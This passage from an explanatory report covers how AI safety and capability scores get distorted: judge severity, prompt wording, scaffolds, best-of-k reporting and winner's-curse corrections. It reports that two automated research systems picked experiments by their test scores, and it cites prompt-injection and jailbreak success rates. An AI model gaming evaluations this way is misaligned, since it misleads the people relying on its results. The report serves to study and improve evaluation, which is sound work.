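Correlation with human grades, the standard check on a judge, would not have caught this. All twelve correlations on the Brazilian essays lay between 0.47 and 0.56, because a judge that takes 150 points off every essay still ranks the essays in the same order. Such severity may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know which of two models is safer, but it is much worse when a score has to stay under a limit. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human reference but failed under one severe judge.

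Sunkavalli also tried to correct the judges' grades, in an analysis that he had not preregistered. He calibrated each judge by comparing its grades with human grades on 100 essays and subtracting the average difference. The share of essays that the severe judge wrongly failed fell to 10%, but it now wrongly passed 16%. Calibration corrected the average but did not remove the disagreement about individual essays.

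The judge can also change between tests. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average grade by 133 points, and all five version changes in the study shifted grades by more than chance could explain. A developer that upgrades its judge between two releases could report a safety improvement, or a decline, that comes only from the change of judge. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. The smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect.

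Judges that differ this much about essays probably also disagree about when partial help with a dangerous request becomes harmful, and the AILuminate data suggest that they do. They may disagree less in safety tests than on essays, though, because a label of "harmful" or "harmless" leaves less room for disagreement than a 1,000-point scale.

### Why studies disagree about wording

Messing's finding that wording hardly matters seems to contradict a large literature. In the best-known result, which Messing himself notes, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that formatting choices alone could change accuracy by as much as 76 points. That is an extreme case, and the models are several generations old. But Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report large effects in newer models too in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions in eight capability tests without changing the right answers,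 and they attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to such alterations. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

The table gives the points lost under the most damaging alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typos, split words and extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
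| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Part of the explanation is that typos do much more damage than paraphrases, and paraphrases are closer to the choices a tester makes when writing instructions. GPT-5 is an exception, but it ran with minimal reasoning. The AILuminate analysis also kept the models' responses fixed and varied only the wording of the judges' instructions. Neither study reworded harmful requests to see how often a model would then refuse them.

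The two studies also report different figures for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, but they measure different things. Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance of the average score to wording, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four versions. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance to alterations of the prompt, but they count every question whose result changes, even if the changes cancel out in the average.

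Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly with each of two wordings, but gets 100 questions right only with the first wording and another 100 only with the second. The score is 80% either way, so wording has no effect on the average, but by the other method it accounts for 31% of the variance. In Messing's model, this variance is the interaction between questions and wordings, and its effect on the average score shrinks as the test grows. The larger figure is also an upper limit, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and can't separate the effect of wording from prediction noise.

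The share of variance due to wording also depends heavily on which wordings count as versions of the same test. Messing requires them to keep the task, the answer format and the scoring the same. He tried a fifth wording on MMLU that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, but excluded it because many of the responses were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had kept it and marked those responses as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance. The exclusion seems right, but readers can judge it only because Messing reported it.

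A small average effect can also hide large effects that point in opposite directions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine prompting methods on four judges grading texts in 27 languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in grades and the choice of method 1.2%, but the interaction between them explained 5.6%. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised one judge's average grade by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered another's by 0.32. A team that has checked its grading prompt with one judge therefore needs to check it again before using a different one.

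### Scaffolds, machines and grading code

Tests of agents involve further choices, including the scaffold. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran OpenAI's models on a set of software tasks with two scaffolds, one of them OpenAI's own Codex. GPT-5.4 solved 54.7% of the tasks with Codex and 50.5% with the other scaffold. The small GPT-5.4 nano solved 52.1% with Codex and 37.4% with the other. The two models look almost equally capable with Codex, where their scores differ by 2.6 percentage points, but the difference is 13.1 points with the other scaffold.

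Other comparisons found much smaller differences between scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models with three scaffolds on 50 tasks. The differences ranged from 0 to 8 points, and only the largest was clearly more than chance. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports an experiment at Shandong University with nearly 500 tasks. The most elaborate and the simplest scaffolds had equivalent success rates to within 5 points, although a third scaffold did worse. Switching scaffolds changed the result on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%.

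How much the scaffold affects a score probably depends on the model and on how much time and computation the agent gets. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that changing the scaffold could lower a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. Messing reanalysed results from the same test for 17 models and six scaffolds. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once he included the variation between scaffolds, the intervals separated none of the pairs.

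Even with the scaffold fixed, an agent's score can depend on the machine it runs on. An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory and processor time, and the system may stop it mid-task if it exceeds a hard limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest resources (p < 0.01). The leading models on such tests are often only a few points apart.

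According to a summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Anthropic compared six levels of resources. Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they helped agents solve more tasks. Preventing crashes removes an error in the measurement, but helping agents solve more tasks changes what the test measures, because an agent with plenty of memory can use methods that would fail on a smaller machine. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since set its resource limits by running tasks with ample resources and then choosing a level that doesn't affect the final scores.

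A test of dangerous abilities that allows too little memory or time understates the danger, because the model fails more tasks and looks less capable than it would be for someone with a better computer.

Grading code can also change a score without anyone intending it. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a 13-point gap between two agents on a test of airline customer service. One agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, so the software graded only about half of its attempts and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu applied the test's own rules to the ungraded attempts, the gap disappeared. The leaderboard had published the full transcripts, so Liu could do this without rerunning either agent.

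## What goes wrong when the best of many runs is reported?

One model can get different scores on the same test because of chance and differences in prompts, judges and machines. Publishing only the most favourable of k runs, called best-of-k reporting, turns this variation into a bias, because the published score tends to err in the developer's favour. A short calculation shows how much this changes the result.

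### The arithmetic of the lowest score

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one run scores $x$ or less. The highest of $k$ independent runs is at most $x$ only if every run is, so the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\max \le x) = F(x)^k$$

On a test of harmful requests, the favourable score is the lowest failure rate. It lies above $x$ only if all $k$ runs do, so

$$P(\min \le x) = 1 - (1 - F(x))^k$$

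(The same arithmetic gives pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples succeeds.)

In the invented test, where the true failure rate is 4% and the limit is 15 harmful answers out of 500, a single run has a 15.1% chance of passing. The chance that none of the 20 runs passes is 0.849 to the power of 20, or 3.8%, so a model whose true failure rate is over the limit has a 96% chance of passing at least once.

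The lowest of the 20 scores will average 12.3 harmful answers, or just under 2.5%. We can approximate this quickly by assuming the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected lowest score is then $\mu - c_k\sigma$, where $c_k$ is the expected highest of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. For 20 runs, $c_k$ is 1.87, which gives 4 − 1.87 × 0.88, or about 2.4%.

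| Number of runs | Chance that at least one passes | Expected lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 56% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 81% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 96% | 2.5% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 2.2% |

Reporting the best of five runs lowers the expected score by a full point, and adding another 45 runs lowers it by less than one more. A developer can therefore mislead readers with just a handful of reruns after disappointing results.

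Readers can't detect this problem from the margin of error either. If the developer puts the usual 95% interval around the lowest of 20 scores, the interval contains the true value of 4% only about 28% of the time.

### What the runs have in common

Picking the best run can improve the reported score only to the extent that scores differ between runs. Twenty runs on the same 500 requests share their data noise, so if those requests are unusually easy or hard for the model, all 20 scores shift together. The table shows the same three models as before, which each fail 4% of the time.

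| How the 4% comes about | One run passes | At least one of 20 passes | Expected lowest of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every request fails 4% of the time | 15% | 96% | 2.5% |
| 40 requests fail half the time, the rest never | 8% | 80% | 2.8% |
| 20 requests always fail, the rest never | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |

A developer whose model behaves consistently gains nothing from rerunning the same test. To exploit chance variation in which requests the test includes, the developer would have to write new requests for each attempt, or run several tests of the same hazard and publish only one.

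The lowest result tends to be lower still if the developer also changes the configuration between runs. Suppose again that equally defensible judges differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Combined with the noise of a single run, the standard deviation is 1.33 points. The lowest of five runs with five different judges will average 4 − 1.16 × 1.33, or about 2.5%, which is about as low as the developer could expect from 20 reruns with one judge.

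### A lucky run or a better model

So far the developer has been choosing among runs of one model. Choosing among different models is different because some of them may really be safer.

Suppose the 20 runs come from 20 checkpoints, whose true failure rates average 4% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The lowest score will be about 2.1%. The checkpoint behind it will have a true failure rate of about 3.5%, so the developer has found a somewhat safer model, and has also overstated how safe it is by 1.4 points. In general, the real share of the apparent improvement is

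$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

which here is about a quarter. A fresh run of the chosen checkpoint would show this, because the luck doesn't carry over and the improvement does. The fresh run should preferably use new requests as well. Otherwise part of the improvement may be that this checkpoint happens to handle these 500 requests well.

The best-known dispute about best-of-k reporting was largely about this distinction. Chatbot Arena scores models using its users' votes, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of direct comparisons. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers asked models who they were in about 5,900 conversations between January and March 2025, to identify those that companies were testing there privately. Besides the 27 Meta variants on the main leaderboard, they found 10 Google variants there and 16 more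 Meta variants on the leaderboard for images.

The researchers had no access to the private variants' scores, so they could not say how much Meta gained. They offered a proof, simulations and an experiment instead. The proof is general. Whenever scores vary at all, $F(x)^k$ is smaller than $F(x)$ wherever $F(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the expected highest of two or more scores exceeds the average. In the main simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the average variant. (A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants, which doesn't match the rest of it.)

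For the experiment, the researchers submitted the same small model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper describes these last two scores as the extremes of what the two versions obtained, so the typical gap was probably smaller.

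LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. In LMArena's simulation, the gain from 50 tests was about 11 points once each variant had 3,000 votes. LMArena also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical submissions overlapped, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but reporting only the best of several runs inflates the score by selecting for that noise.

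In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ, and that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality. They say that helping a company find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for, and that the effect of luck shrinks as new users vote on the released model.

The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are close. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calculates in an appendix that the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each would gain 17.7 points. It uses the formula $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$, an upper limit that is about a quarter too high at $k = 50$. The exact multiplier gives 14.3 points, not far from the operators' 11. If the variants' true scores also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the appendix's estimate of the gain is about 56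 points. Most of that would be real, meaning that Arena voters would keep preferring the chosen variant.

The Arena's operators answered the paper by stressing that they publish only the released model's score. That defence works only if the company releases the model it tested. In an April 2025 statement that Willison reproduced, the operators had said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the Arena was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Willison objected to their defence because a company could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

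Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The operators did plan one change. If a company tests more than 10 models in parallel, they will mark the chosen model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in after its release. A safety test has no stream of new votes to correct a lucky score. The nearest equivalent would be for the developer to choose a checkpoint, run the test once more, and publish that result whatever it is.

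### Choosing the judge and the wording

Messing estimated how much a developer could gain on the Arena if language models replaced the human voters. He resampled the 4,676 comparisons described earlier and calculated the expected gain from publishing the best of 27 variants, first with those comparisons and then with as many votes as a newly launched model typically has.

| Who decides each comparison | Gain with a median of 163 comparisons per model | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
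| --- | --- | --- |
| Human voters | 45 points | 10 points |
| One judge, one wording | 56 points | 41 points |
| Three judges, five wordings | 32 points | 7 points |

Averaging over several judges and wordings cuts the gain from reporting the best run by 43%, from 56 points to 32. Using three judges with one wording, or one judge with five wordings, cuts it only to 46. The projection for more votes is stronger evidence for averaging than this reduction. More votes reduce random variation in every setup, but a single judge with a single wording would still leave a gain of 41 points. These gains are simulated, and nobody has measured how much developers exploit them in practice.

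A developer who can choose the judge may also be able to choose the conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested the extent of this problem in social science, where researchers now use language models to label texts. They took 37 labelling tasks from published studies and formed 2,361 hypotheses, for example that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, always at temperature zero. The researchers then checked whether each set of labels led to the same conclusion as human labels.

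In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. Many of the 18 models were small, but even the seven best could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a true one in 68.1%.

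These figures describe what someone determined to cheat could do. A researcher who picked one reasonable combination without looking at the results would reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and about half the time with the smallest. Deliberate selection can produce wrong conclusions much more often than that, but the gap would be even larger if the errors were independent. Each of the seven best models produced a false difference about 27% of the time. With seven models and at least five prompts to choose from, a researcher could have found a false difference in practically every case if the errors were independent, but the actual figure was 69.7%. The models share many of their mistakes, which limits selection in the same way as shared data noise.

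Labelling two parties' manifestos and comparing the proportions is much like labelling two models' answers as harmful or harmless and comparing the failure rates. The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors. Baumann and colleagues also found that errors were most common when the result was close to the significance threshold, so a large difference in safety should be harder to fake than a small one. They recommend that researchers report every combination they tried, and ideally choose them in advance.

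This can happen without anyone intending it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two automated research systems that design experiments, run them and write the papers. Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between methods, and a test set that they should use only once, for the final score. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked in the same order on all three sets, and recorded which one it selected. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on the training and validation sets had the worst test score, and had each system select again. A system that ignored the test scores would have selected the same candidates as before.

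| Candidate selected, out of 200 trials | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems chose partly by test score, and The AI Scientist v2 did so about half the time even when the other evidence pointed the opposite way. Their designers had let the component that rates experiments see the test results. An automated system can also try many more candidates than a person, which increases $k$.

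The finished papers gave little sign of the problem. Luo and colleagues had another language model check a set of projects, half of which were flawed, for four kinds of flaw, including this one. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. For selection on test results, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%. A better model than this 2025 one would probably find more in the logs, but no auditor can find discarded runs in a paper that doesn't mention them.

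### Correcting a score when the number of runs is known

A reader who knows how many runs there were can undo some of the damage. If $p$ is the p-value that the published run would have had on its own, the corrected p-value for the best of $k$ independent runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a system card reports 10 harmful answers out of 500, or 2%, and a sceptic thinks the true rate is 4%. If the sceptic is right, a single run would produce 10 or fewer harmful answers only about 1% of the time, so the result looks like strong evidence that the true rate is below 4%. But if the reported run is the lowest of 20, the corrected p-value is 0.18, which is weak evidence. This correction is somewhat too strict when the runs share their data noise, because 20 runs that rise and fall together offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 20 independent ones.

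A corrected p-value doesn't give the failure rate. If the developer ran one model 20 times in one configuration and publishes all the scores, readers can estimate the rate by averaging them, because every run estimates the same thing. Estimating the rate is harder when the candidates are different, as with 20 checkpoints, and the reader wants the rate for the one that scored best.

In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) worked out how to correct estimates for economic policies that were picked because they had the best results. One of their examples is JOBSTART, a job-training experiment at 13 sites in the United States. In San Jose, it raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the effects at the other 12 sites were not significant. The government then had 12 new sites copy the San Jose programme, and participants there earned $1,135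 less than the control group. The economists use "winner's curse" for the tendency of the option that looked best to do worse than its estimate. In simulations based on JOBSTART, the usual estimate for the winning site was too high about 85% of the time, and its 95% interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

Their correction uses the fact that, once we know which option won, its score can only have come from the part of the bell curve above the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the value that, if true, would put half of that truncated curve's probability on either side of the observed score.

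Suppose two checkpoints' scores each have a standard error of 0.88 points, and the better one scores 2.8%. If the other scored 5.0%, the corrected estimate is still 2.8%, because a lead that large is unlikely to be luck. If the other scored 3.8%, the estimate rises to 3.0%. But if the other scored 3.0%, the estimate rises to 5.3%, higher than either score. The correction is right on average over many such cases but very erratic when the scores are close. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid, which also keeps the estimate within a range that allows for all the options at once.

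In their second example, they chose the neighbourhoods in 50 US urban areas that seemed to offer children the best prospects. The estimated benefit was 12.25 percentile points of adult income with the usual method, 10.27 with the hybrid and 8.19 with the purely conditional method. The hybrid's intervals were about three times as wide as the usual ones, and the conditional ones about 19 times as wide. In JOBSTART, the corrections changed little, so a selected result isn't necessarily false, and the winner's curse alone can't explain why the copies failed.

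A simpler remedy is to choose the winner on half the data and estimate its score on the other half. This removes the bias completely, but the choice is worse because it rests on less data. In the JOBSTART simulations, the average effect of the chosen site fell by more than a quarter. Language-model testers can often avoid this loss by using all their data to choose the winner and then generating fresh answers from it to estimate its score, which costs much less than opening 12 training centres.

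The bias also affects the bottom of a ranking. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) points out that estimates for low-ranked units are too low, just as those for high-ranked units are too high. Suppose a developer finds the hazard category in which its model did worst, retrains the model and tests that category again. The score will probably improve even if the retraining did nothing.

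Investors face a close parallel. They judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by the variability of the returns, and they can try thousands of strategies on past prices before they show anyone the best. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this by asking how high the best ratio would be if none of the strategies worked. For $N$ independent trials, the answer is approximately

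$$\sigma\,(0.423\, z_{1-1/N} + 0.577\, z_{1-0.368/N})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the trials and $z_q$ is the point on the standard bell curve below which a share $q$ of all draws falls. For 20 trials, the expression in brackets is 1.90, close to the exact 1.87 for the invented test. A strategy is interesting only if it clearly beats this benchmark. The calculation needs both the number of trials and their spread, and a single published result contains neither.

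### When the number of runs is unknown

Most readers of a system card don't know $k$, but they can calculate how large it would have to be before the conclusion failed. The table shows this calculation for the report of 10 harmful answers in 500. The last column gives the highest true failure rate compatible with the report at the 95% level.

| Number of runs behind the report | Corrected p-value against a true rate of 4% | Upper limit for the true rate |
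| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.047 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4.2% |
| 20 | 0.18 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 4.8% |

The claim that the failure rate is below 4% remains statistically significant if the developer made up to five runs, and the weaker claim that it is below 5% remains so for up to about 110. A reader who thinks the developer might have run the test a dozen times should reject the first claim and can accept the second. When the best of $k$ runs is reported, a p-value of $p$ stays below 0.05 after correcting for the number of runs as long as $k$ is at most $\ln(0.95)/\ln(1-p)$. A result with a p-value of 0.034 is no longer significant if there were two runs, while one with a p-value of 0.001 remains significant for up to 51.

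This analysis assumes the runs differed only by chance. If the developer also tried different judges or prompts, the scores were more spread out and the upper limits in the table are too low. A reader could add a plausible figure for the extra spread, but would then be guessing two numbers instead of one.

### When silence is bad news

Readers may also be able to infer something from what the developer leaves out. The economist Paul Milgrom set out the argument in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose five developers have measured failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and each can prove its result if it wants to. If all five stay silent, readers will assume the average, 3%, so the developers at 1% and 2% do better by publishing. Readers then assume that the silent ones average 4%, so the developer at 3% publishes too. The assumed rate for the remaining two is then 4.5%, so the developer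 at 4% also publishes. Only the developer at 5% stays silent, and readers can infer its rate from that.

The same reasoning applies to the number of runs. A developer that ran its test only once has a strong incentive to say so. If readers are sceptical enough, a developer that doesn't say how many times it ran the test probably ran it more than once.

The argument depends on several conditions that safety testing often doesn't meet. Readers must know that the result exists, but outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run. A company may also have a good reason for silence, for example if the details of a test of dangerous abilities would help someone misuse them. Silence is then only weak evidence of a bad result, because readers may be unable to tell developers with bad results from those with good reasons. Readers must also be suspicious of silence, and many aren't. Most importantly,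 the developer must be able to prove what it says. Any company can write "we ran this test once", so the claim should persuade nobody unless there is a log that an outsider can check.

A selected score can still be informative if readers know how the developer selected it. Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021) that the highest results from a larger sample can be more informative than the same number of results chosen at random. This depends on the shape of the noise, and it is true for bell-curve noise.

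In the invented test, the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.88 points, but the lowest of 20 scores has a standard deviation of only 0.39, because it is nearly always between 2% and 3%. A reader who knows that the reported 2.8% is the lowest of exactly 20 runs can estimate the true rate at about 4.4%, and this estimate is more precise than one from a single run reported without selection. The average of all 20 scores would be more precise still, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

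This works only if the noise has no occasional extreme errors and the reader knows $k$, the number of runs. If a faulty judge occasionally misses nearly every harmful answer, the lowest of many scores mostly shows whether that happened. If the reader knows only that $k$ is between 1 and 50, the same 2.8% could mean a true rate anywhere from 2.8% to about 4.8%, before allowing for any other error.

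## Should a report give the best, the typical or the worst result?

If a developer reports the lowest of 20 scores, readers who take it for a typical score are misled. But readers sometimes need an extreme result. To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, they need to know the most it can do, and to judge how it handles persistent attackers, they need to know whether it ever gives in. Typical and extreme results are different quantities, and a developer can measure them openly from the same set of answers.

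### Three figures from the same answers

Suppose a tester draws several samples for every item and grades each as a success or a failure. Mean success is the share of samples that succeed, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. All three are equal when k = 1.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, match each figure to a question about an agent: how well it typically does in one try, whether it can complete a task if allowed to retry, and whether it can repeat a success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its tries. In three tries, its chance of succeeding every time is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98%.

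If a safety test counts a working attack as a "success", pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts works, which equals 1 minus the probability that the model resists all k.

Nobody knows the true success rate on an item. The tester has only m samples, of which c succeeded, and estimates the two probabilities with

$$\text{pass@}k:\; 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k:\; \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

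where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. The samples are interchangeable, so any k of them amount to a fresh set of k tries. The tester can therefore go through every possible set of k and count how many contain at least one success, and how many contain only successes. A set contains no success if all k come from the m − c failures, which gives the first formula, and only successes if all k come from the c successes, which gives the second. Each set gives the right answer on average, so the average over all sets does too, and this makes the estimators unbiased. The score for a whole test is the average over its items.

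Suppose a model answers one item four times and gets two answers right. The four answers form six pairs, of which one has two right answers, four have one, and one has none. The estimate of pass@2 is the share of pairs with at least one right answer, which is 5/6. The estimate of pass^2 is the share with two right answers, which is 1/6.

It is tempting to square the observed success rate of one half instead, which would give 1/4 for pass^2. That shortcut makes models look more consistent than they are. If the true success rate is one half, the right value of pass^2 is 0.25, but the shortcut averages 0.31 over many sets of four samples. The proper estimator averages exactly 0.25. (Two, three and four successes turn up with probabilities 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, and the estimates are then 1/6, 1/2 and 1.)

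Pass@k takes the best answer separately for each item, whereas best-of-k reporting, despite its similar name, takes the best whole run. The two can give very different results. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview ten times with one of their scaffolds, it solved 34.4% of the tasks on average and 37.0% in its best run, but its pass@5 was 52.9%.

### From one try to a hundred

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of tries. If every request carries the same 1% risk, trying each request 100 times will produce at least one harmful answer for about 63% of requests, because 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. If 1% of requests always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do, the share after 100 tries is still 1%. The average rate is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

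An average rate $\bar{p}$ does set limits:

$$\bar{p} \;\le\; \text{pass@}k \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar{p})^k \qquad\qquad \bar{p}^{\,k} \;\le\; \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \;\le\; \bar{p}$$

When all items are equally hard, pass@k is at its upper limit and pass^k is at its lower limit. When every item either always or never succeeds, both equal $\bar{p}$. The three invented models each fail 4% of the time, but their results differ over 20 tries. The share of requests that get at least one harmful answer is 56% for the model with the same risk on every request, 8% for the model that fails half the time on 40 of its 500 requests, and 4% for the model that always fails on the same 20 requests.

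Real models fall in between. The table compares measured results with what a reader would predict by treating all items as equally hard. The results for software agents come from Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, come from a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

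| Result | One try | Repeated tries, measured | Repeated tries, predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview solves a task at least once in 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% |
| DeepSWE-preview solves a task all 5 times | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 solves a task at least once in 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% |
| Devstral-2 solves a task all 5 times | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10% |
| An attack on Opus 4.5 works at least once in 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
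| An attack on Opus 4.5 works at least once in 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |

The prediction for Opus 4.5 is nearly right at 10 tries and far too pessimistic at 100. Someone who had tested only up to 10 could easily have trusted it. The estimators partly protect against this mistake, because they work only when k is no larger than m. With ten samples per item, they can estimate pass@10 but not pass@100.

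Gray Swan, the company behind the Opus 4.5 test, also runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages to 26 models, or 2.8% of messages. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, a person who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break. The 4,508 participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, but only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever broke a model. Many people probably sent just a few messages, and some attackers are much better than others, so the 2.8% is a poor guide to what either a beginner or an expert could do.

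Even the upper limit in the formula assumes that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. An attacker who reads a refusal and adapts the next message may do better. Cisco, which sells security products, compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. Single messages succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%). Conversations succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time, respectively.

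### Matching the figure to the claim

A developer should report the figure that would show that the claim was false if it were. A self-interested developer would often prefer to show a different figure.

| Claim | Figure that tests it | What a self-interested developer would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model cannot do a dangerous task | The strongest result: pass@k, with the most capable version | The weakest run, or mean success |
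| The model refuses harmful requests | The worst result: the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in k tries | The run with the fewest harmful answers, or the rate per try |
| The model does everyday work well | The typical result: mean success | The best run, or pass@k |
| The model does a task right every time | Consistency: pass^k | Mean success |

A developer's sales team would like a high score on a test of hacking skill, while the people arguing that the release is safe would like a low one. If the developer settles on one figure (the best, typical or worst result) and one number of attempts, k, for the test, it can't quote a high score in its marketing and a low one in its safety argument.

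A claim that a model can't do something is false if the model does it even once, so testers should look for the strongest result they can get across both tries and versions of the model. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying capability and Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards, to measure what the public would experience. For some dangerous abilities, it used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. On a simulated influence campaign, that version scored within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and the people being manipulated were simulated. A high best result is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the danger is real.

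For refusals, the version matters in the opposite way. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of OpenAI's model that shared a checkpoint but had different safeguards. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters that screen for biological misuse, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. An average over all the variants would not have shown that the product refused from the start, or that the model refused without its filters only after the update.

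Testers should probably also spread the tries over time, because running them all on one day would miss later changes in a model's responses. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio now regularly reruns its set of 542 biology prompts. Most models' results barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

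An attacker can also switch models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that people will probably try several models when one refuses, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest model they can access. This is the worst result across companies, so no single system card can report it.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

For everyday work, mean success is usually the right figure, because it measures how often a single request succeeds. But a model with a high mean can still be inconsistent, which matters a lot when nobody checks the output.

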